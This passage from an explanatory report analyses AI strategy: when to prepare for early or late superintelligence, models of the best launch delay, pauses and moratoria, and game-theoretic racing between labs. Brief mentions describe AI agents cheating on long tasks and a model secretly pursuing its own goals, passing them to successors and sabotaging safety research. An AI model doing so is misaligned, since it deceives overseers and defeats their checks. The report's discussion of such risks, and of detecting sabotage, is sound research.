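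The researcher then has to account for how likely each arrival date is. If they think arrival around 2035 is twice as likely as arrival by 2027, the break-even point doubles to between 2.6 and 3.1 percentage points. If they think arrival by 2027 is twice as likely, it falls to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The 2027 future scores lower mainly because a fast takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power, and the 2045 future scores lower because China and other authoritarian states are likely to have more influence. Taylor and MacAskill put little trust in the numbers. Taylor calls several of them "illegible guesses", and both say they could easily have ranked short timelines first on another day. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 also multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 given. The more reliable lesson is that preventing a takeover is worth more when the rest of the future is likely to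 go well.

The same multiplication favors long timelines for people trying to improve the future without a takeover, because their work counts only if humanity avoids one. Taylor and MacAskill expect takeover risk to be lower on long timelines, since society would have more knowledge and more safety researchers, and takeoff would probably be slower. They tentatively advise these people to focus on dates around 2045. Long timelines could also add risk, because today's models learn a lot about human values from human writing, and whatever replaces them by 2045 might be harder to align.

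### The case for working on early arrival

Trevor Levin, writing in the newsletter Multiplier (2026), argues that short timelines deserve much more weight than their probability alone would suggest. Levin draws on two arguments from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. If AI takes longer, many more people, including world leaders, will probably start working on the problem, so each person's effort matters most if AI comes soon. People preparing for a near date can also aim their work better, because they have a good idea of which companies, techniques and politicians will matter.

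Levin gives the example of someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year afterward until 2036. If they assume that AI arrives at the end of 2033, they can work for seven years without the degree or five years with it. Both options produce the same amount of work, since 5 × 1.4 = 7.

Levin then replaces the single date with a forecast of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, some of which may come well before or after any particular threshold. The forecast comes from Greenblatt, and Levin multiplies it by rough estimates of leverage:

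| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

A student gives up the first period in exchange for being 40% more effective in the next two. If leverage is ignored, the student loses 15 points and gains 0.4 × 45 = 18, so the degree is worth it. If leverage is counted, the student loses 44 points and gains about 17, so it isn't. The degree stops being worth it once leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times what it is from 2029 to 2036. At Levin's ratio of 3, the degree would have to double the student's effectiveness to break even.

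Levin adapted the leverage figures from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and says they may be "totally wrong". If early work reduces takeover risk three times as much, that is well above Forethought's break-even point of 1.3 to 1.5. But it would only about break even for someone who thinks a 2035 arrival is twice as likely as a 2027 one. Nobody has measured leverage, so the case for focusing on short timelines depends on a number at least as uncertain as the date.

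Another argument for preparing for early arrival first is that people can turn to other work if AI takes longer, but they can't go back and do urgent work they missed. Forethought agrees that preparing for an early date can build a research community that is useful later, but replies that people can't postpone some of the work for later dates without losing something. If a treaty takes ten years to negotiate, someone has to start ten years before the world needs it. The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger for a research paper than for a treaty, an organisation or a career in government.

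In the interview, Ord accepts that work aimed at early arrival is more neglected and more concrete, and that it prepares for the period when society is least ready. But he rejects the advice to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two. He thinks people give too much weight to how foolish they would feel if AI arrived in the fourth year of a five-year project. They might regret starting the project, but it could still have been the best choice given what they knew.

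People with relevant experience who can contribute right away have the strongest reason to focus on early arrival, and Ord and Forethought agree that these people should keep doing so. The advice to focus on early arrival is much less convincing for a student with few useful skills so far, or for someone with a rare chance to build an institution.

### Research that needs years in sequence

Some research has to happen in stages, each depending on the one before. Ord compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders need to finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. Ten times as many researchers may not finish this kind of research ten times as fast, so somebody may need to start it early.

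Of the arguments for early work, Ord was least sure of this one in 2014. Examples he knew from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years at most was enough, and it wasn't clear that the benefit of starting earlier outweighed the risk of working on the wrong problem.

The choice between foundational research and work on present systems also depends on how dangerous superintelligence will be. A new theory of how to build AI adds little if modest improvements to present methods would be enough to keep superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anything like present methods would lead to disaster, and if they are right, improving those methods achieves little, however late superintelligence arrives. The probability-times-leverage rule can account for this by summing over combinations of dates and dangers, instead of over dates alone.

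Suppose work on present systems is worth 2 if present methods can be made good enough and nothing if they can't. Foundational research is worth nothing if superintelligent AI arrives before the research is finished. Otherwise, it is worth 1 if present methods would have been enough and 6 if they wouldn't. These values allow for the chance that the research fails.

| Chance that AI arrives too soon | Foundational research is better if the chance that present methods are inadequate is above |
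|---|---|
| 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 49% |

Someone who expects superintelligent AI soon can still sensibly choose foundational research if they are pessimistic enough about present methods. This assumes that the danger doesn't depend on when the AI arrives. But if it arrives early, it will probably be much like today's systems, so results from those systems are more likely to apply.

### When to learn more before acting

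Ord's 2014 paper describes someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. They may then discover that another danger mattered more, that policy would have been a better approach, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. A researcher can reduce this risk by first studying which danger is most serious, but that also takes time.

Suppose a researcher has a 40% chance of picking the right problem now, or an 80% chance after two years of study. Suppose also that only years spent working on the right problem count. With T years available, acting now gives an expected 0.4 × T useful years, and studying first gives 0.8 × (T − 2). The two are equal at four years, so the researcher should act on their best guess if they have less time than that and study first if they have more.

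Safety researchers don't know when superintelligent AI will arrive. If it is equally likely to arrive in two years or ten, acting now gives an expected 2.4 useful years and studying first gives 3.2. Studying first achieves nothing if AI arrives in two years, but it is still better unless the chance of that is above 75%. A large enough community can do both, with some people acting on the best current guess while others check it.

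Some research is both learning and acting. Ord noted that people might need to do specialised research early to find out whether a risk is real and which parts of it matter. For example, METR discovered that some AI agents cheat on long tasks. This finding informs forecasts and shows developers a fault they can try to fix.

People who can't yet tell which danger matters most can also build up resources that would help against several. Ord's examples include money, political influence and supporters. The value of these resources depends less on guessing the right danger, but there must be enough time to build them up and then use them.

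### Leaving problems to later AI

If AI will soon do research much faster than people, some work may not be worth doing now. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of searching for new drugs by hand, which would help only until AI transformed drug discovery. A foundational research programme that would take people six years might take AI a few months, which weakens the case for starting it early.

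However, the same AI systems would speed up the arrival of superintelligence. Suppose a safety programme has three stages of two years each, and superintelligence would otherwise arrive in six years. If AI makes capabilities research three times as fast and safety research twice as fast, superintelligence arrives after two years. By then safety researchers have done four years' worth of work and finished only two of the three stages. If AI sped up both kinds of research equally, they would finish all three. Ord warns in the interview that AI may well help capabilities research more than alignment or governance.

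People also have to be able to trust the AI that does the work. Ord points out that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could pass them on to the successor it was helping to design. This risk makes some work on present systems more valuable, because methods for checking an AI's research and detecting sabotage could make much more AI labour safe to use later. People need these methods before they hand the research over to AI.

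Forethought describes several other kinds of problem that people can't leave to a later, aligned superintelligence:

- Some arise too early. A politician or company head could use AI that falls short of superintelligence to seize power, and would then control the more capable systems that came later.
- Some opportunities close. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may affect how many such weapons countries build later.
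- Some solutions are slow whatever AI can do. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and officials may need years to learn enough to make good decisions.
- Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one of them had won, it would have no incentive to share.

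By contrast, Forethought sees limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably come late enough for advanced AI to help.

AI's ability to do research also affects the choice between studying a danger and acting on a guess. A researcher could leave much of the studying to AI, but someone would still have to ask useful questions and supply suitable data. Forethought suggests preparing the questions and data in advance so that AI can help with important problems sooner. It thinks gaining even a few months could be enormously useful during an intelligence explosion.

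Anyone who postpones safety work also has to estimate how much of their AI labour companies will devote to it. In the introduction to his interview with Ajeya Cotra about this plan, Wiblin says companies intend to redirect resources to alignment and security when the time comes, but none has committed to a specific fraction of its AI labour. If there is an even chance that they will follow through, a project left for AI to do later loses half its expected value. That is a larger loss than Ord's book suffers from the chance that AI arrives before it can have an effect.

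## Deciding how long to delay for more safety research

Someone with the power to postpone superintelligence could give safety research more time, whereas researchers choosing a project have to take its arrival date as given. For simplicity, suppose that one decision maker controls all AI development, so no rival can build superintelligence during the delay. Research during that time may lower the risk of catastrophe, but meanwhile people die of illnesses that superintelligence might have cured, and everyone else goes without its other benefits.

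### A toy model of delay

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Let P₀ be the chance that launching superintelligence today would cause a catastrophe. Research reduces this risk at a rate of k a year, so after t years the risk is P = P₀e^(−kt). The value of a successful launch falls at a rate of δ a year, because some of the people who would have benefited die first, or another disaster strikes. A catastrophe is worth nothing. If success today is worth V, the expected value of launching after t years is

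V × e^(−δt) × (1 − P₀e^(−kt))

As a share of the value of success, another year of waiting gains about kP and costs about δ(1 − P). Waiting therefore pays until the risk has fallen to

P = δ ÷ (k + δ)

If the risk starts at 50%, δ is 1% and k is 20%, the decision maker should launch when the risk reaches about 4.8%, which takes about 12 years. Other values of k and δ give very different answers, even with the same starting risk of 50%:

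| Rate at which risk falls (k) | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 170 years, 9% risk | Launch now, 50% risk | Launch now, 50% risk |
| 5% a year | 65 years, 2% risk | 22 years, 17% risk | 8 years, 33% risk |
| 20% a year | 23 years, 0.5% risk | 12 years, 4.8% risk | 8 years, 11% risk |
| 100% a year | 6 years, 0.1% risk | 4 years, 1% risk | 3 years, 2.4% risk |

In the two right-hand columns, the wait is short when research is very fast, because a launch soon becomes fairly safe. The wait is also short when research is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile, so the decision maker launches despite a very high risk.

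The starting risk matters less than one might expect. With k at 20% and δ at 1%, the best wait is about 4 years if the risk starts at 10% and about 15 years if it starts at 90%, and in both cases the launch happens when the risk reaches 4.8%. Because the rule sets a level of risk rather than a date, someone who reapplies it every year won't keep postponing the launch unless their estimates change.

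The model leaves out the value of the lives people lead while they wait, and it treats never launching as no better than a catastrophe. Both simplifications favour an early launch.

### Comparing life expectancies

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), a working paper, is the most detailed analysis of this choice. Bostrom asks which launch date would be best for people alive now, and he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, so doing without superintelligence isn't safe either.

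The simplest version is a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

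(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk x below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years of life only to 60, the highest tolerable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

### Adding safety progress, impatience and quality of life

The next version lets the decision maker wait while research reduces the risk. People face a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year before the launch, so this version is close to the toy model with δ at 2.5%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds three complications in turn. The table shows the best delay when the risk starts at 50%.

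| Model | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Also, each extra year of life adds less value | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |
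| Risk at launch in the last model | 48% | 21% | 4% |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. In the choice between launching now and never launching, this cuts the highest tolerable risk from 97% to about 44%. The 97% figure assumes that a year of life a thousand years from now matters as much as next year.

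If life would be better after launch, people lose more by waiting, which shortens the delay. The last complication is that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, and this makes the decision maker more cautious.

The constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A 1-in-40 chance of dying would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, but 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. If the death rate stayed at 0.8%, the 9.4-year wait in the first row would become about 20 years. The right answer is between these two, because the people alive today will die at a faster rate as they age.

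### Moving fast, then pausing

In the models so far, research reduces risk at a steady rate. Bostrom expects progress to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. Progress would slow again after they had solved the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, reaching about 39% when AGI arrives. It then falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The best pause before full deployment lasts 1.3 years and ends with the risk at about 20%. It ends exactly when the annual rate drops from 25% to 5%, so its length largely reflects how long he assumed fast progress would last.

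If the decision maker could also bring AGI forward, the best plan in this scenario would be to skip the five years, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26%. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan depends on the burst of safety progress being just as large after a rushed start. The burst might be smaller, since researchers would have had five fewer years to develop the methods they would then need.

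He also considers a decision maker who doesn't know how dangerous the system is but can test it. A system with a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 95% of the time, and one with a 10% chance fails 10% of the time. Passing is therefore strong evidence against a 95% risk, but it does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios it shortens the pause, because good results justify launching sooner. The best plan is therefore to let the test results determine when to launch, rather than fix a date in advance.

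### Who gains from an early launch

The best launch date differs from person to person. In the life-years model with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left to live would do best with a launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left would want to wait nearly 13 years. People who are poor or ill also have less to lose from a gamble on a much better life. Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, and Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch.

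One argument for a longer delay is that living far beyond about 70 adds little, because by then a person has had a full life. If so, the old gain less from superintelligence, and the young risk losing the normal lifespan they could otherwise expect. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

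### What the model leaves out

The most serious objection is that the paper counts only people who are alive now. For someone who cares mainly about future generations, the main risk of waiting is that some other disaster ends civilisation first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, the toy model with k at 20% recommends waiting 23 years and launching when the risk from AI is 0.5%. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile from this perspective if they made extinction less likely.

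Even a little concern for future people lengthens the best delay. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the life-years model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to protect future generations. With an extinction risk that started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. The longer delay reduced life expectancy from 1,120 to 1,008 years and the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to 6%.

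People alive now also care about more than how long and how well they live. In another comment on the paper, Jan Kulveit pointed out that they want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The paper discusses concern for relatives but treats the effects as roughly cancelling out, since people with grandchildren may want a later launch and people with elderly parents an earlier one. This doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue, though it is unclear how strong that wish is. Another commenter cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked directly.

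In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks developers should get informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. This exposes a weakness in the surgery analogy, because a failed operation kills one patient who agreed to it, while a failed launch would also kill everyone who had refused.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models a sharp fall in death rates before superintelligence is launched, which can lengthen the best pause by decades if people discount the future only slightly. It doesn't estimate the chance of much longer lives without superintelligence, and several commenters asked why. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, but that weaker AI might speed it up. Other benefits could also arrive during a delay, and whatever people gain from weaker AI reduces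 what they lose by waiting for superintelligence. For example, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe a proposed slowdown in which economic growth would still roughly double every year.

These models also assume a rate of safety progress, which nobody has measured. In an interview with Reed (2026), the researcher behind Resolution, a new safety non-profit, said that AI companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. The risk might hardly fall for years and then drop suddenly after a new idea. Someone who used these models after seeing only the slow years would wrongly conclude that they should stop waiting.

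### What Bostrom does and does not claim

Bostrom writes that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In his replies to comments on the paper, he says he wouldn't endorse its focus on existing people as the correct view overall. He thinks the implications of that focus are worth working out because it could be one part of a more complex moral view.

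He also denies that the paper shows that a 97% risk is acceptable. One critic pointed out that the simplest model would equally justify killing 97% of people to give the rest 1,400 years. He answered that the model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and leaves out fairness and much else. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers are the same.

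These replies answer the charge that Bostrom recommends launching at such a risk, but they are less convincing as a defense of how the paper presents its results. He opens it by stating without qualification that developing superintelligence "is not like playing Russian roulette", although the argument for this depends on whose interests count. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for speeding up, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

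### Which uncertainty matters most

The length of the best pause depends more on how dangerous superintelligence would be than on when it will arrive. If AGI is five years away, raising the starting risk from 5% to 95% lengthens the best pause from about four months to five years. If the starting risk is 50%, moving AGI from 5 to 20 years away shortens the best pause only from 1.3 years to 11 months. The date matters more when the starting risk is very high. At 95%, the same change shortens the best pause from five years to 1.3 years, because the extra years of research have already removed much of the danger.

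The arrival date still affects how much time people have to prepare. A decision maker who expects AGI in 2040 but gets it in 2028 may have no tests ready and no authority to pause.

How long to delay also depends heavily on how much is lost by waiting, which is partly a matter of values. Two people could agree on every forecast and still want launch dates decades apart, because one counts the interests of future generations and the other doesn't.

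### What a pause must contain

A pause is justified only if it reduces the risk enough to outweigh the harm of waiting. If superintelligence would prevent every death, about 0.8% of the world's population would die because of a one-year delay. To save as many lives in expectation, the delay must cut the chance of human extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. That would be a modest reduction from a 20% risk, but a 0.5% risk is too small to be cut by that much.

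Delay alone won't reduce the risk. Researchers also need access to the most capable systems, enough computing power to study them, and tests whose results could change the decision. Speeding up the research is also better than extending the pause. In the toy model with a 50% starting risk and δ at 1%, raising k, the rate at which research reduces risk, from 5% to 20% shortens the best wait from 22 years to 12 and cuts the risk at launch from 17% to 4.8%.

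Bostrom lists many ways in which a badly run pause could do more harm than good:

- If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help more.
- Poorly designed rules may create paperwork without making AI safer.
- Work may move to secret or military projects.
- Chips and better algorithms may pile up, so that AI advances in a dangerous leap when the pause ends.
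- Enforcement may require oppressive surveillance.
- A temporary pause may become permanent.

These are possibilities, and he doesn't estimate how likely they are. Some depend on how the pause is designed. For example, a pause that also limits chip production would leave fewer unused chips to drive a sudden leap.

### A pause or a moratorium

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord distinguishes a pause, after which development resumes automatically, from a moratorium, which continues until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. He prefers a moratorium. The difference matters most when people can't agree on whether the system is safe, because a pause would then end in a launch despite the disagreement.

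The toy model can compare a five-year pause with a moratorium that takes 15 years to lift. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and k is 20%. The risk falls to 18% by the end of the pause and to 2.5% by the end of the moratorium. If δ is 1%, the pause has an expected value of 0.78 and the moratorium 0.84, where a certain success today is worth 1. The moratorium is better as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below about 7.5%. If δ is 2.5%, the pause is better, at 0.72 to 0.67, even if the moratorium is certain to end. These figures give a permanent ban a value of zero, which is too low, since people would go on living ordinary lives.

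Ord is unsure what limit a moratorium should set. It could cap how capable systems may become, how much they may improve each year, or how much computing power developers may use to automate AI research. He accepts that a moratorium could provoke a backlash or leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race when it ends. But it could also become easier to maintain over time, as people got used to it and investors stopped betting on superintelligence.

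Ord also thinks the case for lifting it would have to show more than safety. A 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, and the people at risk live all over the world, not only in the countries that build AI. He believes building superintelligence would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity thinks it is desirable.

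## How competition changes a developer's best choice

In the delay models in the previous section, one decision maker controls all AI development. When a developer has rivals, waiting may let a less careful one build superintelligence first. The developer may therefore choose speed over safety, even if every developer would prefer that they all slow down.

Economists analyse such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. The models below use this idea to show when racing is a developer's best choice.

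### Cutting safety to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that differ in capability. A team with capability c chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety), and the team with the highest c − s builds AI first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

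Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is how much it minds a rival winning. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the second team lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety. To win, the second team would have to set its own safety just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. It has no reason to do this if

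s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or total safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and e at 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose total safety, the second team could get a payoff of 0.5 by accepting defeat but almost 0.8 by cutting corners on safety and winning. If e is 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Total safety is the leader's best choice only if e is 0.2 or less. The leader's safety therefore depends on how much the teams mind losing to each other, as well as on the size of its technical lead.

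### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues find the average risk by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and μ. A high μ means capability matters much more than cutting corners.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), again capped at 1.

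Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams increase the risk in every row. When everyone's capability is public, for example, the top two out of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. But extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

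More information also increases the risk in this table. If a team knows nothing about capabilities, cutting precautions adds danger and probably won't change who wins, but a leader that sees a rival close behind knows it has to cut them to stay ahead. In this model, ignorance is always at least as safe on average as having information, but public information can be safer than private information. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 67% if all capabilities are public and 78% if teams know only their own. Public information also lets a leader with a large enough lead take every precaution.

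### A private prize and a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast three labs would go through takeoff, the period between AI that automates AI research engineering and AI that exceeds top experts in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research, devotes 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A lab that devotes more to capability research finishes takeoff sooner, but it reaches dangerous levels of capability with less safety knowledge.

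A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize. Finishing a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival to the prize by 2.5.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
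| A common rule sets the same research share for every lab | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule maximises the labs' combined payoff. It nearly stops capability research, but takeoff still ends because computing power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the risk would fall only to 47%.

The difference comes from how much safety a lab demands in return for another month of delay. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H), where e is the mathematical constant. Under the common rule, the labs accept an extra month if it lowers H by at least 0.0025, the monthly discount rate. Racing labs demand much more:

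required reduction in H = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.083

Here N is the number of labs, r is the discount rate, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The contest's sensitivity, κ, measures how much each month's lead improves a lab's odds. The discount rate is multiplied by three because a catastrophe would destroy all three labs' stakes, but each lab counts only its own. The rest of the sum comes from the contest. A racing lab therefore requires 33 times as large a safety gain to justify a month's delay as the labs would if they decided together.

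### How much the contest explains

Racing adds about 69 percentage points to the risk. When Gan removes the contest first, the risk drops from 75% to 12%, which eliminates 91% of that increase. But if each lab first has to count all the danger its own research creates, the risk drops to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards eliminates only 39% of the original increase. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted danger strengthen each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will take much bigger risks for the same prize.

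The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25% risk at racing speed instead of 75%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if it is done before making the labs count one another's losses, and 20% if it is done after. The average is 44%, so by this measure the labs' disregard for one another's losses explains more of the gap than the contest does.

In this model, if one lab alone adopts the common rule's pace, it achieves only about 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would achieve if it applied to everyone. Its two rivals cut research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. The rivals produce most of the remaining risk, and if they had not slowed at all, the risk would be about 61%. A voluntary promise by all three labs would be unstable because each could gain by speeding up again.

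Safety audits without a speed limit, like those in the White House accord of September 2026, leave each lab with the same reward for arriving early, so in the model the labs keep racing. The audits could still make the race less dangerous. If they led every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall to 54%, even though the labs would raise their research share to 75%, which is all the computing power left. The common rule with the same share for safety would reduce the risk to 4%.

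All these figures depend on assumed inputs. The 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, then chose the contest's sensitivity to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but not whether it is that strong. It also leaves out the revenue labs earn during takeoff and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

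Varying the inputs one at a time roughly shows how much each matters. In Gan's main checks, removing the contest first closed 69% to 96% of the gap. When the risk at racing speed was only 15%, it closed 35%.

### When rivals can see and respond

Each lab in Gan's model chooses one pace and keeps it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time in response to each other. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. Disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves, which means advancing no faster than safety knowledge.

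A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which racing would bring on a disaster:

| Hazard from racing | With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

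If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is lower than this gain, the two firms are jointly better off racing, so neither has a reason to pace. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up (1 − g)α of its own growth. When the hazard is higher than (1 − g)α, a firm does better by pacing whatever its rival does.

Between the two limits, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Both would be better off if both paced, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless should race too. The threat of a future race can keep both firms to an agreement, since each knows that if it speeds up, its rival will follow.

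That threat deters cheating only if the rival notices soon enough. In an example with the profit rates above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm in the model's units. Cheating is worth 0.34 if the rival notices immediately, but almost 0.42 if the rival never does. When firms can hide new models for long enough, they stop pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside AI companies, such as METR, could help by revealing progress before a company releases its models.

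This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safest. But the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to each other, so they can use information only to work out how much safety they need to cut. In a longer race, rivals can also use it to punish cheating. Publishing the research itself would also slow the labs in Gan's model. If they published every capability finding immediately, none of them could get ahead, so they would slow to the common rule's pace. In practice, publication is delayed, and foreign rivals could use the findings too.

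### Racing at a loss

Firms may race even when they expect to end up worse off than if no one raced. Suppose a firm values winning without a catastrophe at 5 and a catastrophe at −10, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. Winning is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1 on average. A rival's victory is worth −4, because the firm faces the same risk with no chance of the prize. If staying out won't stop the others, the firm is better off racing.

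Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that this happens once the number of firms passes a critical level. Each firm in their model divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed instead of safety, which increases the danger. In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power, but the risk still rises with more competitors, from 53% with two racing labs to 75% with three and 81% with four.

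Whether extra resources improve safety also depends on the number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, they may also improve safety when there are few competitors, because each firm can then put more into both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few firms but improve it in one with many.

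UChicago Harris also reports that if one company can credibly commit to a slower, safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. Gan is less optimistic, finding that when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of a company's value, but speed up if it is small. Either way, the companies may sincerely want a rule that binds all of them and still race without one.

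### How people behaved in an experimental race

Models assume that developers calculate their best choice, but real people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants as rival technology companies. In each round, each participant chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

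The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices after the first round | Expected points each in nine rounds if both always choose unsafe |
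|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 27 |
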